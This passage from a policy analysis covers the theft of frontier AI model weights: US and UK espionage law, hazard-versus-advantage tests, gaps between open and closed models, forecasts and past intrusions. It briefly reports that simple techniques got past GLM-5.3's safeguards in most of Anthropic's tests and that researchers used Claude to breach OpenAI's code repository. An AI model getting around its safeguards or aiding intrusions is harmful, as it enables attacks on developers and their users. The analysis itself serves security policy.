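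In October 2026 the department used the same law against Zhisuan, the startup incubator that had backed it, and three related entities. The sanctions restrict Americans from investing in them. The department did not have to prove intent to benefit the Chinese state, which prosecutors had failed to prove in court two months earlier. VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) still describes Ding as convicted of economic espionage.

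### Other laws a prosecutor could use

People charged with stealing trade secrets have often broken other laws. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* lists computer crime, wire fraud and interstate dealing in stolen property. In economic espionage cases, it adds acting as an unregistered foreign agent and, occasionally, disclosing classified information. Wire fraud, which means using electronic communications in a scheme to obtain property by deception, carries up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors could seek a longer sentence for wire fraud than for economic espionage, without mentioning a foreign government.

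The main computer crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, works well against outside hackers but poorly against insiders. The Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that people do not exceed their authorized access by using it for an improper purpose, so an engineer whose job includes handling the weights might not break this law by copying them.

Willful violations of export controls can also bring up to 20 years in prison, but the charge would require a rule restricting export of the stolen model. The Commerce Department does not enforce the diffusion rule, and that rule's threshold was based on computing power rather than on what a model could do.

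Classified-information law carries the heaviest penalties, up to life imprisonment for giving national defense secrets to a foreign government, but it does not normally cover private work. President Obama's 2009 executive order on classification covers only information that the government owns, produces, has others produce for it, or controls. The espionage statutes use the broader phrase "relating to the national defense", but courts have generally applied them to information that the government itself kept closely held.

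The NSA's reports on the hacking ability of the models it assesses are presumably classified, so a spy who stole one could face life in prison. The same spy would face up to 15 years for economic espionage for stealing the model's weights from the developer's own computers, although the weights would be far more useful.

### Knowledge that is secret from the start

American law does treat one category of privately created information as secret from the start, and lawyers call it "born secret". The Atomic Energy Act restricts information about designing, making or using nuclear weapons, producing the material for them, and using that material to generate energy. The government reads the act as covering this information from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen working from public sources, unless officials have declassified it. Anyone who passes it on intending to injure the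 United States or help another country can be imprisoned for life.

The government tested this reading in 1979, when it persuaded a federal judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer had relied on public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the Constitution allows such a broad rule.

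Jason Ross Arnold's proposal to treat the methods behind high-risk models as state secrets would move AI in this direction. But the Atomic Energy Act is easier to apply because it defines its secrets by subject, and a physicist who writes down a bomb design knows its subject. Model weights have no single subject, because the same file can help with tax returns and with hacking. A law could restrict weights after an assessment of what the model can do, but a law that restricted them from creation would need a criterion known earlier, such as the computing power used in training.

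Such a law would also affect far more people than nuclear secrecy does. Weapons laboratories and their contractors hold most restricted nuclear information, and their staff expect to need security clearances. AI companies employ many foreign researchers and sell access to their models to the public. The law would need an exception for selling a restricted model's answers, or companies could no longer sell that access.

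### The British offense

The UK treats state-linked theft of trade secrets as a national security crime. Section 2 of the *National Security Act 2023* makes it an offense to obtain, copy, keep or disclose a trade secret without authorization if the "foreign power condition" is met. The condition is generally met if the person acts for or on behalf of a foreign power and knows or ought to know it, or if the person intends to benefit a foreign power. The maximum sentence is 14 years.

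Section 2's definition of a trade secret protects careless developers more than the American definition does. The information must be something that one could reasonably expect its holder to protect, "whether or not it is actually" protected. If an AI company guarded its weights poorly, that could weaken an American prosecution because the defense would argue that the company's measures were not reasonable, but the same argument would not help a thief charged under section 2.

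Section 2 applies to thefts committed anywhere in the world if a British person or company holds the secret. Otherwise, at least part of the conduct must take place in the UK. The section would cover a hacker in Moscow who copied the weights of a London laboratory, but probably not one who copied an American company's weights from servers in California.

As in the United States, a model's capability does not matter under section 2 of the UK's *National Security Act 2023*. The secret only needs actual or potential industrial, economic or commercial value that would fall if others learned it. Section 1, which carries up to life imprisonment, comes closer to a capability test. It covers information to which access is restricted, or could reasonably be expected to be restricted, to protect the safety or interests of the UK. The information does not have to belong to the government. Prosecutors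 could argue that any sensible country would restrict access to a model that can find flaws in the software of power grids. They would also have to show that the thief acted for a purpose they knew, or ought to have known, was harmful to the UK, and that the foreign power condition was met. Applying section 1 to private model weights would be new, and a court might well resist it.

### One file and three thieves

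Suppose three people each copy the weights of the same AI model from a company in California. The model is good enough at hacking that the NSA would worry if it were stolen.

The first works for a commercial competitor that wants to sell a cheaper chatbot. Ordinary trade secret theft fits almost perfectly, since the competitor gains money and the developer loses sales. Prosecutors could add a computer crime charge if the person broke into the network. The model's hacking ability would not change the charge, but it might affect the sentence, because judges can consider how serious the offense was. The sentence still could not exceed the ordinary maximum. A thief who took one model's weights might face only one count of trade secret theft, which carries at most ten years, whereas each of the seven categories in Ding's case supported a separate count.

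The second thief is a foreign intelligence officer, who could be charged with economic espionage. The United States has jurisdiction even over a foreigner abroad if an act that furthered the crime took place in the United States, but getting the defendant into court is difficult. Prosecutors first charged Pangang, the Chinese group in the pigment case, in 2012. They spent years trying to serve it with a summons that a court would accept, then went to the appeals court twice over whether it had immunity as an arm of the Chinese state. The trial began on July 7, 2026, and the government dropped the case six days later without explaining why. An intelligence officer who stays in their own country would be even harder to try, so an indictment would mainly serve to name the country responsible.

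The third is an employee who posts the weights online because they believe everyone should have them. This may do the most damage, since criminals, terrorists and every foreign government could download the model, yet it is the hardest of the three to fit into either offense. Ordinary trade secret theft requires an intent to give someone an economic benefit. Prosecutors would say that anyone who downloads an expensive model for free receives such a benefit, and the employee would reply that the purpose was political. Economic espionage requires only knowledge that a foreign government will benefit, and an employee who publishes a leading hacking model can hardly doubt that one will. Chhabria's reading of the law would allow the charge. But the Ninth Circuit's instruction is meant for cases with evidence of "foreign government sponsored or coordinated intelligence activity", and there would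 be no such evidence against this employee.

In Britain, section 2 would cover the intelligence officer if the developer were British. It would cover the competitor's spy only if a foreign power were involved, and the employee only if they intended to benefit a foreign power. British law has no general crime of stealing trade secrets, so cases outside section 2 would depend mainly on computer misuse law and civil claims.

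### Writing capability into a crime

A legislature that wanted punishment to reflect a model's abilities would have to decide how a thief is supposed to know about them. The NSA's classified threshold for hacking could not define a crime by itself, because people must be able to find out what the law forbids. A jury might also have to decide whether a thief understood the model's abilities, which even its developers may dispute.

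Formal designation would avoid most of this. The government could designate a model after testing it, and the developer could mark the weights so that anyone with access knew their status. Prosecutors would then have to prove only that the thief saw the marking or knew about it. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act already has a similar provision, which allows up to ten years in prison for hackers who obtain and pass on information that the government has formally determined needs protection for reasons of national defense or foreign relations. But designation would come too late for a model stolen during training or before its first assessment.

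Heavier penalties would do little to deter a foreign intelligence officer who does not expect to be tried in the United States. They would matter more to employees, who are easier to arrest and whose help an outside thief may need. A law against knowingly publishing or handing over the weights of a designated model would also cover employees who post them online, without requiring proof of whom they meant to benefit.

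## Absolute hazard or relative advantage

A government that wanted to designate some models as too dangerous to lose would first have to decide whether to measure how much harm a model makes possible or how much it adds to what a thief already has. Most of the disagreement about model theft stems from this choice, so two analysts could agree on every fact about a theft and still disagree about whether the loss was strategic.

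### The two tests and a marginal version

The absolute-hazard test is whether the stolen model could cause grave harm in the thief's hands, regardless of what other models the thief has. To apply it, someone has to choose how much harm counts as grave and judge whether this thief could cause that much with this model.

The relative-advantage test measures how much the theft adds to what the thief already has or could soon get. An analyst can compare the stolen model's capabilities with those of the thief's best alternative, or estimate how long the thief would have needed to catch up.

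A marginal version of the relative test measures the addition in harm. If H(m) is the harm a particular thief could do with model m, then:

marginal harm = H(stolen model) − H(best model the thief could already use)

The thief's best alternative to the stolen model may be a model of their own, one that is free to download, or a closed model they can rent. Someone who already pays for Claude Fable and then steals its weights gains no new capability but escapes the developer's safeguards, so the marginal harm could still be large.

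Developers can report both the absolute risk from their models and the marginal risk, which is the risk those models add given what everyone else has. Mowshowitz praises Anthropic's August *Risk Report* for covering both.

### A worked example

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale of general capability. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a stolen model that scores 7 points above the thief's own best is worth about six months of progress. At the 6 points a year typical of non-reasoning models, the same gap would have been worth 14 months. A thief whose models improve by only 10 points a year would need more than eight months to gain those 7 points.

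The table below uses invented scores. In this example, a thief could do no grave harm with a model that scores below 160 points, and 100 units of harm with any model that scores 160 or more.

| Case | Thief's best model | Stolen model | Time gained at 14 points a year | Harm with stolen model | Marginal harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 157 | 6 months | 0 | 0 |
| B | 155 | 162 | 6 months | 100 | 100 |
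| C | 159 | 161 | 7 weeks | 100 | 100 |
| D | 163 (free download) | 170 | 6 months | 100 | 0 |
| E | 145 | 159 | 1 year | 0 | 0 |

The thief gains six months in cases A, B and D, but of these, the theft makes new harm possible only in case B. In case C the thief gains only seven weeks but still acquires a dangerous ability. In case D a free model has already passed the danger threshold, so the stolen model is dangerous but adds no harm.

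The sudden jump at 160 points is artificial. A better hacking model is still useful to someone who already has a good one, so harm could keep rising above the threshold. If every point above 160 added another 5 units of harm, the theft in case D would add 35 units. The marginal harm depends on whether harm levels off above the threshold or keeps rising, which is hard to know for any real ability.

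Leaving the marginal version aside, the two main tests sort thefts into four groups:

| | Theft adds a lot to the thief's capability | Theft adds little to the thief's capability |
|---|---|---|
| **Model could cause grave harm** | Strategic on both tests. A gang that has only free models steals a much better hacking model. | Strategic on the absolute test only. A state with a strong hacking model steals another of similar strength. |
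| **Model could not cause grave harm** | Strategic on the relative test only. A state whose companies are a year behind steals a model that is good at engineering but below every danger threshold. | Strategic on neither. A company steals a model slightly better than one it could download. |

The marginal version usually covers thefts in the top left cell. It also covers thefts like case C, where a small gain in capability takes the thief past the threshold.

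### The measured gaps

Any thief can already use open-weight models, so the gap between open and closed models shows roughly how much stealing a closed model adds for a thief with no AI industry of its own. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index. In October 2025 it had measured a gap of around three months, according to its *Open-weight models*.

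These figures show that the conversion from points to months is rough, because at 14 points a year, 8 points would take nearly seven months. The two measures do agree for one important model, Kimi K3, which scored 157.3 when it came out in July. That was about 5 points below Claude Fable 5, a gap that equals a little over four months at the trend rate. The closed frontier had first passed Kimi K3's score in March, also a little over four months before its release.

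Even that gap is uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% intervals run from 154.7 to 159.7 for Kimi K3 and from 159.3 to 165.8 for Fable 5. At the extremes of these intervals, the real gap could be anywhere from almost nothing to 11 points, equivalent to more than nine months. The range is probably narrower, since both scores are unlikely to be wrong by so much in opposite directions.

For a Chinese thief, the gap between American and Chinese models matters more. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States and that Chinese models had trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. The American testing center CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. The leading open-weight models in these comparisons are Chinese, so the two gaps overlap.

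CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) dates a model by finding an earlier American model of similar ability. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers and tested the model on cyber, software, science and mathematics tasks. It then combined the results into one estimate of ability using item response theory, a statistical method. Overall, GLM-5.2 matched a model that OpenAI had released six months earlier.

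*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, measures the gap in hacking alone. The institute gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and longer attacks on simulated networks. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the frontier on the short tasks and nearly seven months behind on the networks. The institute had previously measured gaps of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

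In the newest measurement, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3 scored about as high on a cyber-only version of Epoch AI's index as closed models had six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report scores of 160 for GLM-5.3, 165 for Claude Mythos Preview and 171 for the best closed models of October, but warn that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

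| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open and closed models since January 2026, general ability | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023, general ability | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, general ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
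| Barry | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Most of these gaps are probably underestimates. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, compares results on public benchmarks with results on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. It finds that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. However, private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often rent open models from outside hosts, which may run the models badly.

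Benchmarks that the best models have nearly solved also hide differences. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record, which is compatible with a lag of several months. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on a set of graduate-level science questions and Mythos Preview 92.9%. But on CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1%.

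The frontier may also be moving faster than the trend used in the worked example. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November. The trend predicted about 168. If the pace has increased, 7 points represent less than six months of progress. However, Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese developers could fall up to nine months behind as they face export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

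All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. A thief who took an unreleased American model might gain more than the comparisons suggest, while a state with a secret model of its own might gain less.

### What a general score reveals about one dangerous skill

Models with stronger general capabilities are usually better at hacking too, but the correlation is too weak to predict to within a few months when a particular hacking ability will appear. The clearest example is Kimi K3, whose general score was about four months behind the frontier. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether models could write exploits for 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe result, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, while the leading models achieved it for an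 average of 20 flaws.

This is close to a direct measurement of the marginal version. In July, stealing a leading model would have taken a thief who had only Kimi K3 from none of these exploits to about half, although the gain on the general index was four months. Kimi K3 still earned 32% of the available marks, because the benchmark also gives marks for the earlier steps of an exploit. Partial marks can hide a failure at the step that matters, as with written trials in biology.

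Kimi K3 still completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with no active defenders in one of ten attempts, while the two most capable models did so in six and seven. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own once it had initial access. A thief interested only in such targets would mostly gain reliability from a stolen frontier model.

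The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the weakness. That would make sense if the closed models refused to write exploits for the distiller, because the student model would then have no exploits from them to learn from. If so, distillation may be a poor substitute for theft in the areas where developers have the strongest safeguards.

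A developer can also catch up in one skill much faster than it catches up overall. Less than a month after Kimi K3, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which had gained strong hacking abilities late in its training. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding flaws, slightly above Claude Mythos 5's 83.8%. On a test of writing exploits, it scored 54.4%, well below Mythos 5's 78.0%. By these scores, stealing Mythos 5 would have given a thief a large advantage over GLM-5.3 in writing exploits but none in finding flaws.

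The same problem arises with research automation among closed models. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 is only 1.5 points ahead on the company's own version of the index, or about a month of progress. On a test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. He suspects the general score understates the model's abilities because Anthropic did not train it in many general skills. Judged by the general index, the theft of Model 2 would look like a minor loss, even if the thief wanted it for research.

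The hacking results do not show how much a model could help with biological work. The UK institute says its findings do not support conclusions about other capabilities, and the gaps in the table do not measure the ability to help with weapons. A developer needs to compare its model with the best open one on pathogen-related work before claiming that a thief would gain little help from it in that area.

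### How each test goes wrong

A model that meets the absolute test still meets it after everyone has the ability. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) described GLM-5.3 as having strong capabilities of the same kind. Simple techniques got around its safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests. In a separate test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 used fixes that had not yet reached users to write working exploits for six versions of Firefox, at about $1,000 each.

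A thief who took Mythos Preview in April would have gained an ability that no free model offered. By October, the same theft would have added much less. Project Glasswing's partners had also found more than 10,000 flaws by then, so the harm possible with either model had probably fallen, at least against software whose users had installed the fixes. The absolute test would give the same result on both dates unless the fixes had brought the possible harm below the grave level. A company that relied on that test alone could spend heavily to protect an old model when the money would be better spent protecting a newer one.

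One practical advantage of the absolute test over the relative test is that a developer can apply it without knowing what model the thief already has. Suppose someone steals a model that scores 170. An American competitor with a model at 168 gains less than two months of progress, a Chinese company at 160 gains nearly nine, and a criminal group using a free model at 158 gains more than ten. The developer has to choose its security measures before it knows which of them will break in.

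In that example, the group with the fewest chips has the largest measured gain. A Chinese company backed by the state could run many more copies, so its smaller gain might cause far more harm. Measuring the increase in harm instead would account for this, but a developer would then have to estimate the thief's hardware, skills and intentions as well as its models.

The relative test can also make a dangerous theft look minor because the thief is close behind, as in case C. The marginal version handles that case correctly, provided someone has measured the dangerous ability itself and knows roughly where the threshold lies.

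Both the relative test and its marginal version can also fail gradually. If developers weakly protect any model within 3 points of the best free one, and each such model leaks and becomes the new free baseline, five rounds can raise the baseline by 15 points, more than a year of progress, although no single theft looked serious. An absolute limit would stop this at some point, so it makes sense to keep one even when deciding most security questions by marginal harm.

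### Which test each line uses

Proposals to draw the line at help with biological or chemical weapons combine the absolute and relative tests. Uplift is relative, since it compares a model with other means. But Google DeepMind compares the model with a world without generative AI, so the spread of free models does not by itself take a model back below its threshold. In that respect the threshold works like an absolute one. The company's choice of security is relative, because it depends on which thieves would gain from the model.

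OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking is absolute, because a model can meet it even if every competitor has one just as good. But a state would steal such a model mostly for an advantage over its rivals. For example, a new software flaw is much less useful to a spy agency once the defenders' own models have found it.

Theft of a model that can automate research raises two fears. A rival could use it to catch up or pull ahead, which is a relative advantage, or a thief could use it to build something nobody can defend against, which is an absolute hazard. The distinction matters most if the thief already has a similar model. Stealing another would then change little in the race between states, but the thief's existing model would remain just as dangerous, and better security at the victim's company could not remove that danger.

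The dissenters' argument from substitutes is relative, as was the diffusion rule's exemption for open-weight models. The view that broad economic and military advantage makes theft strategic is also relative, because a state gains no power over rivals that have the same model. That view therefore depends most on the size of the measured gaps. The average American lead since 2023 has been seven months, well short of the one to three years in Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War. Those who consider a lead that short decisive must also believe that AI systems will soon be rapidly building better ones.

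## When states make frontier weights a top espionage target

Both tests concern what a thief would gain. How hard a state tries to steal a model depends on how valuable its officials believe the model is, and they may come to see it as valuable well before or well after the capability exists. A priority target is an asset to which a state will devote its best people, its rarest tools and years of effort. Once a developer's weights become a priority target, the developer needs SL5, which it can't build quickly.

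### Why targeting may come before capability

A foreign intelligence service can't test an unreleased American model, so it has to judge the model's capabilities from released products, company statements, leaks and reports from its spies. If a developer keeps a breakthrough quiet, foreign officials may miss it for a while, but publicity alerts them. After the NSA's warning about encryption in December 2026, any government could infer that unreleased American models had found something important.

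A state may also start early on purpose. Operations in the top class of RAND's scheme take several years, so a theft in 2029 could begin in 2026 with a recruited employee or a hidden foothold in a supplier's network. The spies could start without knowing which model they would steal, as long as they knew there would be a valuable one by the time they got in.

Even a top cyber power can mount only a handful of these operations a year, so it has to weigh stealing AI weights against stealing military plans and government communications. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart argued that weights will become a higher priority. She said a model that can replace highly competent workers and do much of AI research would be "one of the most valuable resources on earth", which would increase the incentive to attack it. She added that even if China caught up, other countries with strong cyber forces would have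 reasons to attack.

### What takes years to build

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.), developers could make some security improvements fairly quickly with coordinated effort, but securing hardware supply chains and facilities would likely take years. Private companies also lack the classified intelligence that would show them who is trying to break in.

AI chips are an example of the delay. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor to keep other software out of their memory, and commercial chip designs generally ignore attackers who can physically handle the hardware. A developer cannot fix either problem alone and has to persuade the chip maker while the next chip is still being designed, because "influence over roadmaps cannot be gained retroactively".

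Vetting staff is also slow. The draft standard has five grades of vetting, and the upper ones require interviews with the employee and with people who know them. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet people well enough on its own or needs the government's help. But in 2025 Thiergart called government clearance processes too slow for the AI industry.

Suppose a state makes one company's weights a priority target in January 2027 and needs two years to steal them. If the company notices immediately and starts a three-year building program, it finishes a year after the theft. These numbers are invented, but a company that waits for evidence of an attack before it starts building will finish too late whenever building takes longer than stealing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore advise organizations that might eventually need the highest security levels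 to plan their buildings, staff vetting and supply chain checks now, even if they will not finish for years.

### Forecasts of when it will happen

The most specific prediction comes from *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about rapid AI progress. The supplement has China stealing the weights of the leading American model in early 2027. By then, the model greatly speeds up AI research and China is about six months behind. The American government learns of the theft within a month and helps the company improve its security. Getting from SL3 to SL5 takes about 12 months, even as a top government priority.

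Dean sometimes writes "we model" for these events, but the date of the theft is a judgment based partly on anonymous polls of security professionals at AI security workshops. Respondents strongly agreed that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030, and most thought that SL5 would need top-priority government help and more than six months. People who attend such workshops probably worry about theft more than their colleagues do, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

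The forecast of insider spying does involve calculation. Dean assumes that about 0.5% of employees with access to a leading American company's secrets were leaking them in 2024, roughly the rate of spies among the most important staff of the Manhattan Project, and that the rate doubles to about 1% by 2026. In 2027 the company cuts the number of people with access to 200, and Dean still thinks at least one of them is likely to be a spy. That follows from the assumptions, since a 1% rate gives an 87% chance of at least one spy among 200 people. Dean then supposes that the last spy loses access when the company cuts the group to 100. At the same rate there would still be a 63% chance of a spy, so this step depends on much better vetting.

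Dean's definition of security is also less demanding than it sounds. A company meets it if it has a 95% chance of stopping the relevant attacker from stealing the weights within two months. At that level, a company facing an independent attempt every two months would have a 26% chance of losing the weights within a year.

The theft Dean forecast is not yet due, but events have already tested some of the steps leading up to it. Dean expected the leading American companies to reach SL3 in 2026, which was close. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that reviewers put both companies at or just below that level. Dean also expected China to lag by about six months, which was close to what Epoch AI measured. But Dean expected China to start merging its AI companies into one national project around the middle of 2026, and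 there was little sign of that in September, when American agencies accused six separate Chinese companies of distillation.

The SL5 Task Force forecasts when protection will be needed, not when a theft will happen. In May 2025 Thiergart wanted American companies to have the option of SL5 within three years, and thought most of the work had to happen in one to two because human-level AI might be less than two years away. She said the effort was "probably about three years late" but could still succeed. In March 2026 the Task Force published its first draft standard, with a target of 2028 or 2029, so the goal may have slipped by a year or more.

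Progress so far makes even the later target look difficult. Thiergart informally estimated in 2025 that most frontier companies were just finishing SL2. If two of the leading ones are now at about SL3, they have gained one level in 19 months. Two more levels at that pace would take until early 2030, and the upper levels are much harder to reach than the lower ones. This is a crude projection from estimates by different people, but companies would clearly have to speed up to meet the target.

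RAND gives no date for when states will make frontier weights a top espionage target. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave it to each company to decide which attackers to expect. They note, for example, that a company could reasonably protect its weights at level four and its training methods at level two if it thinks spies are more interested in the weights. This division of labor is sensible, but companies have a financial reason to underestimate the threat.

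Arnold thinks states have already made frontier weights a top espionage target. He wrote in August 2025 that Chinese intelligence services were "very likely" targeting American AI companies with sophisticated operations. He cites a former FBI director's statement that the bureau was opening a new China-related counterintelligence investigation every 12 hours. That is about 730 a year, but it covers Chinese espionage of every kind, so it is evidence of a large general effort and very weak evidence about model weights.

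Manifold's betting market *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of…* covers whether Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic will disclose before 2027 that hackers have stolen a model's weights. In May 2026 the price implied a 41% chance, but traders had staked so little play money that a single bet of 78 units moved the price from 43.3% to 39.6%. Two automated traders that explained their bets put the chance at 18% and about 25%, partly because companies have strong reasons not to announce such a theft. By early December none of the four had announced one.

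| Forecast | Made in | Basis | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean: China steals the leading American model in early 2027 | April 2025 | Judgment, with polls and some calculation | Not yet due; earlier steps partly right |
| Thiergart: companies need the option of SL5 within three years | May 2025 | Judgment | Later draft aims for 2028 or 2029 |
| Arnold: China is very likely already targeting the companies | August 2025 | Judgment | No public proof for or against |
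| Thiergart and colleagues: SL5 ready by 2028 or 2029 | March 2026 | Planning target, based on companies' own forecasts of automated research | Not yet due |
| Manifold: 41% chance of an announced theft before 2027 | May 2026 | Thin play-money betting | None announced so far |

None of these forecasts is based on a tested model of how intelligence agencies choose their targets. The forecasters agree that the danger is near, but they read one another's work. Thiergart cited *AI 2027* in her talk, and one Manifold trader used Dean's date as a reason to bet against a theft in 2026.

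### What intruders have taken so far

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues had found no confirmed public case of weight theft, and none has come to light since. Weights from Meta and Mistral have leaked, but without any known espionage. However, outsiders and disloyal employees have gained access to other valuable things.

| Date | What they reached | Did they get weights? |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | About 14,000 pages of Google documents on AI chips and data centers | No |
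| 2023 | An internal OpenAI forum | No |
| Before 2026 | Microsoft's email systems | No |
| April 2026 | Anthropic's Mythos Preview, through a misused access key | No, only use of the model |
| September 2026 (date reported) | OpenAI's internal code repository | None reported |

In the April case, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform. They obtained a key that let them send requests to several models, including the restricted Mythos Preview. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's document, puts the exposure at roughly two weeks. Anthropic ended it within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors could use the models but could not copy the weights, and Anthropic could revoke their access.

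In the OpenAI case from September, three researchers at Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with help from Anthropic's Claude, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026) reports that they reached an internal code repository before telling OpenAI about the flaws. Weights should be much harder to reach than code, which many engineers need every day. Still, a state agency has far more people and money than Hacktron and would not have reported the flaws to OpenAI.

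The evidence for actual weight theft is weaker than it first appears. Arnold writes that Chinese intelligence probably already has access to weights, but he relies on Harris and Harris, who had heard claims of regular theft from company insiders, so the two sources are not independent.

The clearest evidence of foreign interest is the distillation campaigns. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) lists the targets as Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, which are all the leading American model families. Six Chinese companies evidently thought these models worth a large and risky effort. But companies distill models to improve their products, and this does not show that an intelligence agency has assigned its best people to stealing the weights. Distillation may even partly explain the lack of known thefts, because a company that can distill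 most of what it wants has less need to steal the weights.

### Closing the other routes

Anthropic also argues in its August *Risk Report* that stealing the weights becomes comparatively more attractive as the company blocks other ways of getting its models' abilities without safeguards. ai.rud.is lists three of these measures. Anthropic checks customers' identities more strictly. It is moving to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days so it can detect misuse spread over many requests. It also rewrites some of the text a model produces while working, so a rival learns less by training on it.

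Suppose a rival would get 100 units of value from having a model's weights and can get 70 by distilling the model. Theft then adds 30. If better defenses against distillation reduce the 70 to 40, theft adds 60, which doubles the reward for stealing the same model. American chip controls could raise the reward in the same way.

The argument is more believable because it implies that Anthropic must spend more on security, which is against the company's interests. But it holds only if the defenses work. Anthropic tested them by training other models on Claude's answers. It found that the defenses clearly reduced what those models learned about coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. When Anthropic wrote the report, the defenses covered only Fable 5, and it called them "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to bypass them. Distillation was therefore still an alternative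 to theft in the summer of 2026, though perhaps one that was becoming less effective.

A company should strengthen the security of its weights at the same time as it closes other routes, including distillation. Leaving distillation open would give rivals most of the value in order to protect the rest. Anthropic also expects the job to become harder because it is adding computing power from providers whose security is uneven, and because it expects the models to improve faster than the defenses around them.

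### How little silence proves

The more likely a theft is to become public, the more strongly the absence of publicly confirmed thefts suggests that none has happened. The numbers that follow are illustrative.

Suppose that, before considering the silence, an analyst puts the chance that someone has stolen a frontier model's weights at 40%, and that any such theft has a 20% chance of becoming public. Out of 100 imaginary worlds, 40 contain a theft. It becomes public in 8 of those and stays secret in 32. Adding the 60 worlds without a theft gives 92 in which the public hears nothing. The chance of a secret theft, given the silence, is therefore 32/92, or about 35%. In general, if *p* is the starting chance of a theft and *d* is the chance that a theft becomes public:

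chance of a secret theft, given silence = *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

With the same starting chance of 40%, the answer changes as follows:

| Chance that a theft becomes public | Chance of a secret theft, given silence |
|---|---|
| 5% | 39% |
| 20% | 35% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 80% | 12% |

The upper rows are probably closer to the truth for theft by a state, since many of RAND's experts said that such attacks rarely become public. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the theft. If it does, it may keep quiet to avoid alarming customers and investors. A government that learns of the theft through its own spies may also keep quiet, to protect those spies. The intrusion into OpenAI's forum happened in 2023, but the public learned of it only in 2024.

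Betting odds have the same problem. If a single theft has a 20% chance of becoming public, a market on whether a company will announce one shouldn't go above 20%, even if traders are certain the theft will happen. A price of 41% makes sense only if traders think companies are much more likely than that to disclose a theft, or expect several thefts.

The lack of a public case counts more against the insiders' claim that states regularly steal leading models than against the possibility that one state has done it once. If states had stolen weights ten times, and each theft independently had a 20% chance of becoming public, the chance that at least one was publicly known would be 89%. With a 5% chance each time, it would be 40%. The thefts would probably not be independent, since a method that escapes notice once may do so again. This makes it somewhat more likely that there would be no public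 case, though not enough to change the conclusion.

The lack of a public report is stronger evidence against a theft when more time has passed. If a theft has a 20% chance of becoming public in each year after it happens, three years without a report would lower an initial 40% estimate that a theft occurred to about 25%. A few months without a report about the models of late 2026 barely lowers the estimate.

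If laws required companies to report stolen weights, a lack of reports would be better evidence that companies had detected no thefts, though they could still have missed some. Under Anthropic's proposal, companies would report to a government agency, so officials could know about a theft that the public never hears about.

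## Whether today's models have crossed the line

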